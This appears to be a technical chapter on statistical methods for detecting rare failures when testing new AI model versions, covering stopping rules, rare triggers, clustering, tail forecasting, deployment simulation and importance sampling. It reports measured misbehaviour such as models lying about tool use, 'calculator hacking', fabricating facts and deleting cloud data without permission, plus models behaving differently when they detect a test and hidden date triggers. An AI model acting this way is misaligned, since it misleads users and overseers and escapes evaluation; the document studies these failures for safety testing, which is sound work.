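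Lindon and Malek's test is of this kind. It models events as an *inhomogeneous Poisson process*, in which events occur independently at a rate that can vary over time. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) uses the same model and adds running bounds on each version's expected number of events and on the difference between them. In the long run, evidence accumulates at the same rate in both tests, so an operator can see how often each version fails, as well as which fails more, without a slower test.

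According to Lindon and Kallus, a large streaming company uses their method to monitor all its active A/B tests. In one test, a code change meant to speed up playback made it crash. The test detected the resulting increase in customer calls for help almost immediately.

### Models that fail without an error message

The Netflix work relies on events that software or customers report. When a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, the server still records a successful request, and the user may never complain. A grader therefore has to find these failures, and the test should count as events only those that people confirm.

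The two-version test still works with confirmed failures, provided the grader and reviewers are equally likely to catch each version's failures. Suppose the versions are equally safe and traffic is split evenly, but the grader catches 60% of the candidate's failures and 40% of the incumbent's. The candidate then accounts for 60% of the confirmed failures, and a test for a doubled failure rate raises a false alarm after about 290 confirmed failures on average. Hiding the version's name from reviewers removes one source of bias, but an automated grader may still detect one version's failures more easily.

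The test would not be as fast in the running example as it was at Netflix. In a case that Lindon and Malek report, it took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices, whereas a candidate with a 1% share of traffic in the running example produces about one severe failure a day.

Comparing full distributions is even less suited to rare failures. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian are right that averages can miss an increase in extreme delays, but their confidence bands are equally wide across the whole distribution. At a 5% false-alarm risk and 10,000 observations per version, the measured distributions must differ by more than 5.7 percentage points to trigger an alarm. This method would need about 14 billion requests per version to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000.

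Testing whether the models differ at all is not useful here either, because developers usually intend a new model to answer differently. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which covers systems whose true results arrive late, distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones that should not trigger a costly response.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) applies likelihood ratios to single outputs. A second model scores a response after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm when the scores are at least 1/α times as probable for an incorrect response as for a correct one. In practice these probabilities have to be estimated from past responses, which weakens the guarantee. The two-version test avoids this problem because the operator sets q and so knows it exactly.

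### Three rules for stopping

An operator could use any of three stopping rules, each of which controls a different error: stop at the first confirmed failure, stop when there is evidence that the candidate fails more often than the other version, or stop when the upper bound on its failure rate is low enough to expand the trial.

| Stop when | Error controlled | Error not controlled |
|---|---|---|
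| Reviewers confirm a candidate failure | Passing a version with failure rate p or higher after n exposures: at most (1 − p)^n | Rejecting a candidate as safe as the incumbent |
| The likelihood ratio reaches 20 | Rejecting a candidate no worse than the incumbent: at most 5% | Keeping a worse candidate in the trial for a long time |
| The running bound falls below a chosen limit | Expanding a candidate whose rate exceeds the limit: at most 5% | Holding back a candidate that is safe enough |

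The error limit for the first rule assumes that the grader and reviewers catch every failure. The rule keeps harm low during the trial, but if the trial runs long enough, it rejects almost any version that fails at all. A candidate that fails on 1 request in 20,000, the same rate as the incumbent, has a 78% chance of being stopped within 30,000 exposures. The rule makes sense for a failure so serious that one case justifies withdrawing the version, or for a failure that the incumbent is known not to produce.

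With the second rule, the 5% limit also covers candidates that are safer than the incumbent, since their failures make up less than q of the total. If the operator tracks 20 categories of failure separately, the union bound raises the threshold from 20 to 400. As with the fixed-sample comparison, the absence of an alarm does not show that the candidate is safe. Stopping at an alarm tends to exaggerate the measured difference.

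The third rule needs a bound that remains valid under repeated checks. The ordinary zero-failure bound is enough if the operator will expand only after a clean run, because the candidate can then pass at only one point, after about 30,000 exposures for a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the trial continues after a failure, the ordinary bounds also let the candidate pass at later points with one, two or three failures. A candidate whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 then has about an 11% chance of passing at one of these four points, rather than 5%.

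Lindon and Kallus's method gives a suitable bound. Let L be the number of failures that a given rate would produce on average in the exposures so far. After k failures, with the method's tuning constant set to 1, the operator can rule out any higher rate once

k! × e^L / (1 + L)^(k + 1)

reaches 20. For a clean run this happens when L is about 4.7, so the bound is 4.7/n instead of 3/n.

| Failures seen | Exposures for a limit of 1 in 10,000, one planned check | Exposures with unlimited checks |
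|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 47,500 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 72,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 93,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 112,000 |

A candidate with the incumbent's failure rate of 1 in 20,000 typically needs about 300,000 exposures, or a month at a 1% share of traffic, to show that its rate is below 1 in 10,000. It will usually have some failures before it passes this test.

Molitor and colleagues make a related distinction for studies of people's preferences, which can stop when an effect is significant, when its estimate is precise, or when both are true. In their tests, the chance of stopping early was often above 50%, and the sample size often fell by more than 25% on average. A precise estimate alone would not justify expanding a trial, however, because it can show that a failure rate is too high.

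An operator can apply all three rules in the same trial. For example, she could withdraw the candidate after a single failure of the most serious kind, or if the likelihood ratio for other failures reaches 20, and increase its share of traffic only when the running bound is low enough. If the second and third rules each have a 5% error limit, the chance of an error in at least one of them is at most 10%.

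## Failures that need a rare trigger

The sample sizes so far depend only on p, the overall failure rate. Many failures, however, need something particular in the request or its circumstances, such as an unusual file format, a user in distress or a tool that the model seldom uses. Call this the *trigger*. If it appears in a share h of requests, and the version fails with probability c when it is present, then

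p = h × c.

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could come from a trigger in 1% of requests that causes a failure 1% of the time, or from a trigger in 1 request in 10,000 that always causes one. If the operator draws requests independently from the traffic and the version answers each one once, about 30,000 requests give a 95% chance of seeing a failure in either case. The difference matters when a test repeats requests, runs at an unrepresentative time or reaches only some users.

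### Repeated answers and varied queries

Suppose two versions both fail on 1 request in 10,000. One has *scattered* failures, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing each time it answers any query. The other has *concentrated* failures, always failing on one query in 10,000 and never on the rest. A developer draws 1,000 queries from past traffic and has each version answer every query 1,000 times.

The version with scattered failures will fail about 100 times in its million answers. In 90% of tests, none of the 1,000 queries contains the trigger, so the version with concentrated failures never fails. In the other 10%, it fails at least 1,000 times, usually on a single query. A developer who applied the rule of three to a million clean answers would put this version's failure rate below 1 in 333,000, a bound about 33 times lower than the true rate.

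With M queries and R answers to each, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − h × [1 − (1 − c)^R])^M.

Answering each query repeatedly raises the term in square brackets from c towards 1, so it helps when c is small and makes no difference when c is already 1. For a trigger that appears in 1% of queries and causes a failure 1% of the time, 1,000 queries answered once each have a 90% chance of producing no failures. Answering each query 100 times reduces that chance to 0.2%. The same number of answers to different queries would do at least as well, so repetition is useful when varied queries are scarce.

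Precision follows the same pattern. If B is the variance of the elicitation probability between queries, and W is the average variance of answers to the same query, the measured failure rate has a variance of

(B + W/R) / M.

More queries reduce both parts, while more answers per query reduce only the second. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) proves a similar result for language models that grade other models. In the example, the standard error is a tenth of the true rate when failures are scattered, but when they are concentrated it is three times the true rate, however large R is.

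Differences between queries can also account for most of the variation in practice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in scores on MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, to differences between the questions. Its test-planning method therefore adds new questions first and tries other wordings only when there are no new questions left. However, wording can also have a large effect. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a harmful query, without trying to get around the model's refusals, could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude.

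*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on the same 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, running each prompt up to 100 times. With three answers per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 for safety and Gemma-3N-E4B scored 0.978. With 100 answers per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B failed in about 7.8% of answers and Gemma-3N-E4B in about 19.5%.

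Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing can hide large differences between models may be true, but the number of answers cannot explain these figures. On the same prompts and settings, three answers per prompt give the same failure rate on average as 100, only less precisely. Applying the short test's scoring rule to the long test's answers gives scores of about 0.92 and 0.88, so the two tests probably used different methods to judge or combine the answers.

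The comparison also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Gemma-3N-E4B's failure rate is about 4 times as high as GPT-OSS-20B's if only harmful content counts, 11 times as high if unclear refusals count too, and 2.5 times as high if incoherent text is added. Broadwater's estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, but they measure only the failure rate on those 90 prompts. A set of 90 has a 40% chance of missing a trigger that appears in 1% of queries.

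### When the trigger cannot occur during the test

If the trigger cannot occur during the test, h is zero, so p is also zero and the run will be clean regardless of the number of exposures.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about which wild mushrooms are safe to eat, and people ask about them only in October. If the failure rate averaged over the year is 1 in 10,000, it is about 1 in 830 in October and zero in every other month. A million exposures in March would show no failures, but about 2,500 in October would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Spreading 30,000 exposures evenly over the year would give the same chance, because about 2,500 of them would fall in October.

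Other triggers appear only after release. A coding agent might delete backups once it is connected to customers' backup systems, but customers can't connect it during the trial. A version might also behave differently after a certain date, either because of a fault or because somebody tampered with its training. Most developers wouldn't hold back a candidate for a year to wait for such triggers, so they have to create the missing conditions in a separate test or keep grading answers after release.

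Traffic can also drift so that a rare trigger becomes more common. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of requests that use a certain tool. If 1 request in 100,000 uses the tool during the trial, the overall failure rate p is 1 in a million, and 30,000 exposures have a 97% chance of showing no failures. If the tool becomes popular and 1 request in 1,000 uses it, p rises to 1 in 10,000 without any change to the version. Some drift is deliberate, as with jailbreaks, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) lists among the changes that can make catastrophic failures significantly more common in deployment.

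Kaur points out that a clean test on one mix of requests doesn't limit the failure rate on another mix unless some assumption links the two. All the failures could lie in a kind of request that is nearly absent from the test but dominates later use. One such assumption is that no kind of request becomes more than k times as common after the test, in which case the failure rate can rise at most k-fold. With k at 5, a clean run of 30,000 exposures supports a bound of 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. An operator can check this assumption only for the kinds of request she thinks to count, which excludes any trigger nobody has thought of.

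A failure rate therefore depends on the requests a version receives as well as on the version itself. Eshra and colleagues tested models on artificially generated prompts and found that their estimated failure rates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated. They warn against reading these estimates as failure rates in deployment. Live traffic has the advantage that its requests are real. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the real queries were a sample of ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

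### When only a few users meet the trigger

Suppose a service has 50,000 users who each send 20 requests a day. Five of them keep their records in an unusual database, and the candidate would corrupt that database on every request they send. If the candidate served everyone, it would fail on 1 in 10,000 requests.

The operator gives the candidate 3% of the traffic for a day, or 30,000 exposures. If the software assigns each request separately, the chance that the candidate receives none of the 100 dangerous requests is about 5%. If it assigns whole users, the candidate gets 1,500 people, and the chance that they include none of the five who send those requests is about 86%. Running the trial longer does not help while the same people keep the candidate, so the operator would have to move it to new users.

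Assigning each user to one model version keeps the model's behaviour from changing between messages, but it makes exposures *clustered*, because one person's requests tend to be similar. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if outcomes for the same user are no more similar than outcomes for different users, and 1 if each user's requests all succeed or all fail. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that another request from the same user fails, given that one has failed.

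With an average of m requests per user, clustering multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose ρ is 0.1. After one day, m is 20 and the design effect is 2.9, so the 30,000 exposures are worth about 10,300 independent ones. After a week with the same 1,500 users, m is 140 and the design effect is 14.9. The 210,000 exposures are worth about 14,100 independent ones, so seven times the traffic provides only 36% more information. More requests from these users could never raise the number of independent exposures above 15,000, the number of users divided by ρ. With 20 requests per user, comparing the two versions in the running example would take about 1.1 million exposures per version instead of 371,000.

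Test prompts cluster as well, because developers often write many variations on one template. Kaur calculates that when prompts come in families of 25 with ρ at 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also finds that treating prompts in widely used test sets as independent overstates how much evidence they provide.

The design effect is a formula for variance, and Kaur cautions against using the reduced sample size in an exact binomial calculation. A *beta-binomial* model, which gives each cluster its own failure rate, is more accurate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) uses this model for small test sets with clustered questions. For the 1,500 users after one day, with p at 1 in 10,000, the chance of a clean run is 5% if requests are independent. With ρ at 0.1, the chance is 36% using the reduced sample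 size and 20% using the beta-binomial model.

An operator who has seen no failures cannot estimate ρ from the trial. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) addresses a similar problem, where test questions come from only a few sources, by using earlier results to estimate the variation between sources. An operator could likewise estimate ρ from records of the incumbent's failures, if the candidate's failures cluster in much the same way.

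A trial can also exclude the users whose requests contain the trigger. Suppose 80% of requests come from free accounts and the trigger occurs only there, perhaps because teenagers rarely pay for the service. The incumbent serves everyone and fails on 1 request in 20,000. The candidate would fail twice as often on the same traffic, but the operator offers it only to paying customers, so it never fails in the trial. The trial provides no evidence about how the candidate behaves on free accounts, and no adjustment to the data can make up for that.

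### Sampling high-risk requests more heavily

An operator who knows which requests carry most of the risk can test them more often. Suppose a filter picks out the 1% of requests that lead to 90% of the candidate's failures, and the failure rate is about 1 in 110 for these high-risk requests and 1 in 99,000 for the rest. For a fixed number of exposures, the most precise estimate comes from sampling each group in proportion to its share of traffic multiplied by the square root of its failure rate. In this example, about 23% of the exposures should be high-risk requests.

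On a service with a million requests a day, the operator could send the candidate 23% of the high-risk requests and 0.78% of the others, for a total of 10,000. With inverse propensity weighting, each failure on a high-risk request counts as about 4.3 failures in the estimate for all traffic, and each failure on any other request counts as about 129. The estimate is as precise as one from about 60,000 requests sent to the candidate at random.

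This causes about 21 severe failures that day instead of one, perhaps many of them among vulnerable users. If human review is the bottleneck, the operator can improve the estimate without causing extra failures by keeping the traffic split unchanged and having reviewers read a larger share of the high-risk answers.

Oversampling makes a run with no failures weaker evidence against unexpected triggers. If the 10,000 exposures produced no failures, the 95% upper bound on the overall failure rate would be about 1 in 2,600, compared with 1 in 3,300 for random sampling. The bound is higher because only 7,700 exposures came from the requests thought to be low-risk, where an unforeseen trigger is most likely to be.

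### Forecasting the riskiest queries in a larger deployment

Sampling a query repeatedly can reveal a small elicitation probability that a single answer would miss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a set of evaluation queries, and estimate each query's elicitation probability, q, by sampling many answers and taking the fraction that fail.
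2. Convert each q to a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and record what fraction of the queries scored at least as high as each of them.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these fractions against the scores, using least squares.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n should exceed, where n is the number of deployment queries, and convert that score back to a probability.

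If the line fits, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln q for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose that, according to the line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a q above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a q above 1%. Between those two levels, −ln q falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives 2.05, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have a q of about 13%.

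The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of maxima. For many distributions, the largest of many draws approximately follows a *Gumbel distribution*. The logarithm of the fraction above a given score then falls in a straight line at high scores. Not every distribution behaves this way, and a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the evaluation set.

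The main tests covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The researchers used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model instead of sampling answers.

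The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler *log-normal* method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

| | Extrapolation from the top ten | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest elicitation probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

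The extrapolated forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But if the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. For a deployment of 10,000 queries, increasing the evaluation set from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error from about 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

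A deployment may produce many failures even if its riskiest query has a low elicitation probability, because small risks add up across queries. The researchers therefore also forecast the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each deployment query once. Using 1,000 evaluation queries, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

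In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers used 10,000 queries in total, sampled at least 100 answers to each, and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts of whether any query's elicitation probability would exceed 50% were correct three quarters of the time. This test is closer to what an operator would measure, but it covers only one model, and matching keywords is a rough way to grade answers.

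All these results assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the researchers did not study what happens when they differ. They suggest taking evaluation queries from past use or a small beta test, but acknowledge that a beta test misses changes over time. They also note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it.

The forecast also fails for the version with concentrated failures, because in 90% of evaluation sets of 1,000 queries, every elicitation probability would be zero, leaving nothing to extrapolate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* warns of this weakness. It also proves that two distributions of scores can be very close by standard measures even when their highest scores in a large enough deployment are very different.

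The same paper tests this weakness in a game where a model must keep a password secret. Every prompt tries to extract the password, but only 0.32% contain text optimised to defeat this particular model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. When the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest group and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from about 3.1 to 13.8.

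The paper proposes fine-tuning the model itself until its riskiest scores follow the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold, and it helped nearly as much when the evaluation and deployment prompts came from different groups. But the training needed examples of the deployment prompts, which a developer does not have for a trigger that has not yet appeared.

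## Testing a version before users see it

A live test can detect a severe failure only after it has reached a user. *Replay* avoids this harm by running past conversations through the candidate without showing users its answers. It is also not limited by the candidate's share of traffic. In the running example, a live comparison at a 1% share takes about 25 days. With replay, a developer who has enough stored conversations can run 371,000 of them through the candidate as fast as her computers and graders allow.

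### Comparing answers to the same prompts

In a replay, both versions can answer the same prompts, so a difference in the mix of requests cannot explain a difference in failures. McNemar's test uses only the prompts where exactly one version fails, because the others provide no evidence about which version fails more often. If the versions have equal failure rates, a prompt where only one fails is equally likely to count against either. Seven failures by the candidate alone and one by the incumbent alone would give a one-sided p-value of 3.5%.

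How much the pairing saves depends on how often both versions fail on the same prompt. Let pA and pB be the two failure rates and pAB the probability that both versions fail. With n prompts, the measured difference has a variance of about

(pA + pB − 2pAB) / n.

If failures are scattered, the two versions almost never fail on the same prompt, so pAB is close to zero. The developer still needs about 371,000 prompts for 80% power, but can now run both versions on the same set. Suppose instead that failures are concentrated, and that the candidate fails on every prompt the incumbent fails on and on an equal number of others. Only the candidate then fails whenever the two versions disagree, so five disagreements are enough for an alarm, and about 134,000 prompts give 80% power.

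Some evidence from OpenAI fits better with failures being scattered across prompts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5's original answers with new answers from the same model to the same prompts. Accounting for the pairing hardly changed the margins of error, as one would expect if the model seldom fails twice on one prompt. To compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, OpenAI uses Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of answers as independent. That probably matters little when failures are scattered, but the test could miss a difference between the models when failures are concentrated.

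### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI's version of replay is called Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet.
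4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

The last step makes the method unusually easy to check, because if a developer publishes both sets of rates, outsiders can see how far off the forecasts were.

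The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of the service's traffic. Another model graded the responses for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as help with violence. The other nine include falsely claiming to have finished a task.

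Using real conversations also makes the test harder for a model to recognise, which matters because a model may behave better when it detects a test. When GPT-5.2 had to judge whether transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For the study's standard test sets, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the results.

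### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the public account of the study, gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Forecasts and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

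The team also tested whether the method could predict if a category would become more or less common. They compared it mainly with *challenging prompts*, real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, which OpenAI uses in its system cards. Among harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts.

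That gap is only limited evidence that the simulation predicts better. Nine of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the team studied retrospectively. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where successive models had produced no failures on the test set, so the test predicted no change. Small test sets do have this weakness, but without those three cases the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

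The direction of a change may be easier to forecast than the rate itself because the team compared one simulation with another, so errors common to both partly cancel. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, while the measured rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but the simulations correctly predicted a large increase.

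### What the forecasts got wrong

Before seeing the results, the team predicted that the simulation would beat a much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. The results did not support this. The team scored each forecast by how improbable the observed counts would be if that forecast were correct. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

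The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

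The simulation predicted the threefold increase in lying about tools almost exactly, which no forecast based on the old rate could have done. But it was wrong about *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A developer who relied on it would have expected an improvement and released a worse model. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current system.

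Three common or badly forecast categories (lying about tools, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) account for about 80% of the differences in score between the two methods. Without calculator hacking, the totals would be nearly equal, with the old rates still slightly ahead.

Williams and colleagues' explanation is that many categories hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and that the simulation has a steady bias that matters most when little has changed. The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times. But a forecast of no change is easy to beat in those categories, because it is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5 times, and nobody can tell before release which categories they will be.

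The comparison of rates with challenging prompts was more favourable to the simulation, which did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, the team corrected a mistake in the forecasts for these prompts after seeing the results, so it does not present this as a confirmed prediction. The correction helped the rival method, which makes deliberate bias unlikely.

### Where the errors came from

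Williams and colleagues separated the error caused by the simulated environment from the error caused by using older conversations. To measure the first, they had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own real conversations a second time. The model and prompts were the same, so any systematic difference in failure rates came from the simulated environment. To measure the second, they compared GPT-5.4's answers to those prompts with its answers to prompts from the GPT-5.2 period.

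The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was that the test generated answers with different software from the real service, and says it has since fixed this. Changes in what people asked caused smaller errors than expected. But failure rates drifted from week to week while one model was in use, often by more than they changed at the next release. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this drift.

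Imitating the environment is even harder when an agent edits files or sends messages. Running the candidate on live systems can cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. It tried this on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, giving the imitator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitator lacked the extra information, the simulated session was chosen only 11.6% of the time.

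### Replaying public conversations

Most outside researchers have no access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, slightly better than chance.

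Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see this reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. WildChat contains conversations with older ChatGPT models, so it may also be a poorer guide to other companies' services.

### The rarest behaviour it can detect

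OpenAI gives two detection limits for this work, which differ by a factor of almost six. The first is about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000, and comes from the check for new kinds of misbehaviour after GPT-5.4's release. It rests on four assumptions:

- the sample contains about 700,000 real conversations;
- the search finds every new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times;
- there are at most ten new kinds;
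- the total chance of missing any of them is at most 5%.

By the union bound, each kind may have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an average of 20 appearances in the sample of 700,000, a rate of 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit of about 1 in 233,000 for the same sample, but only if the search could detect a new kind of misbehaviour from a single example. Requiring ten examples is more realistic, though it still assumes that the automated search detects every kind that appears at least ten times.

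OpenAI gives the other figure in its public account, where it says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It gives no derivation. The study took the prompts for its GPT-5.4 forecasts from about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, so the figure may be the rate at which a sample of that size would contain one case on average. At that rate, the sample would have a 63% chance of containing at least one case.

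On that reading, behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 will probably not appear in the simulation, while behaviour more common than 1 in 35,000 would almost certainly have appeared often enough for the search after release to detect it. If the same search covered only 200,000 simulated conversations, its detection limit would be 1 in 10,000, which is the candidate's failure rate in the running example.

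There is little evidence so far that the search works. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this was one fairly common behaviour, and the team already knew about it. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of it appearing at least once is about 10%.

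Errors in the simulation also affect a replay that finds no failures. If a million replayed conversations produced no failures, the zero-failure bound would be about 1 in 333,000. But if the simulation made failures 21 times rarer than they are in real use, as it did for calculator hacking, the bound for real use would be only about 1 in 16,000.

### Forecasts in later system cards

The July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 includes new forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, such as a rise of about 40% in sexual content that breaks OpenAI's rules, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and a fall of about 40% in bad responses about mental health. OpenAI treated a change as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing many categories, so about one in every ten unchanged categories could produce a false alarm.

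The card does not check the forecasts in the previous system card (GPT-5.5). OpenAI says the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison. When the new simulation was used to reproduce GPT-5.5's measured rates, the card reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests the simulated environment but not the forecast, because the model and the prompts were already in use.

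The card's results for coding agents inside OpenAI come closer to a real check of the simulation. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of actual internal use found increases of a similar size. However, some of the prompts came from employees' use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely on GPT-5.5 traffic alone. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports another simulation, with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

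### Importance sampling

Replay protects users but does not reduce the number of answers needed to see a rare failure. *Importance sampling* can reduce that number for a given prompt. The developer draws answers from a second model that fails often, then corrects for the difference between the models.

Let P(x) be the probability that the version under test gives answer x to the prompt, and S(x) the probability that the second model gives it. After drawing k answers from the second model, the developer estimates the prompt's elicitation probability as

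(1/k) × the sum of P(x)/S(x) over the answers that fail.

Suppose the version under test gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the second model gives it half the time. Each time the second model gives that answer, it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. This happens in half the draws, so the average per draw is 1/10,000, the correct rate.

The second model produces any failing answer x with probability S(x), and x then counts as P(x)/S(x), so its average contribution is S(x) × P(x)/S(x) = P(x). Adding up these contributions over all failing answers gives the true elicitation probability, so the estimate is unbiased as long as the second model has some chance of giving every failing answer that the tested version could give. To calculate P(x), the developer runs the answer through the tested version and multiplies the probabilities it assigns to each successive piece of text.

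An unbiased estimate is right on average over many tests, but it can still be almost useless to a developer who runs only one. Suppose the version under test has two harmful answers, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The second model gives one of them half the time and the other once in a million draws. In 500 draws from the second model, the developer will almost certainly see only the first answer and estimate the failure rate at 1 in 20,000, half the true value. In about one test in 2,000, the other answer will appear and be counted as 50 failures, which raises the estimate to around 10%, a thousand times too high.

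In this example, the variance is about 25 times as high as it would be if she had sampled directly from the tested version. Yet the result would usually look very precise, with about 250 harmful answers that all have the same small weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and describes a search for a second model that makes every kind of failure more common by a similar factor.

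The ideal second model would give only failing answers, in the same proportions as they occur among the tested version's failures. Every answer would then have the same weight, and a single sampled answer would give the exact failure rate. Developers normally can't build such a model, but they can choose the closest one available. Making the second model more harmful does not always help, because its answers may also become less like the tested version's.

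### Fewer samples for each prompt

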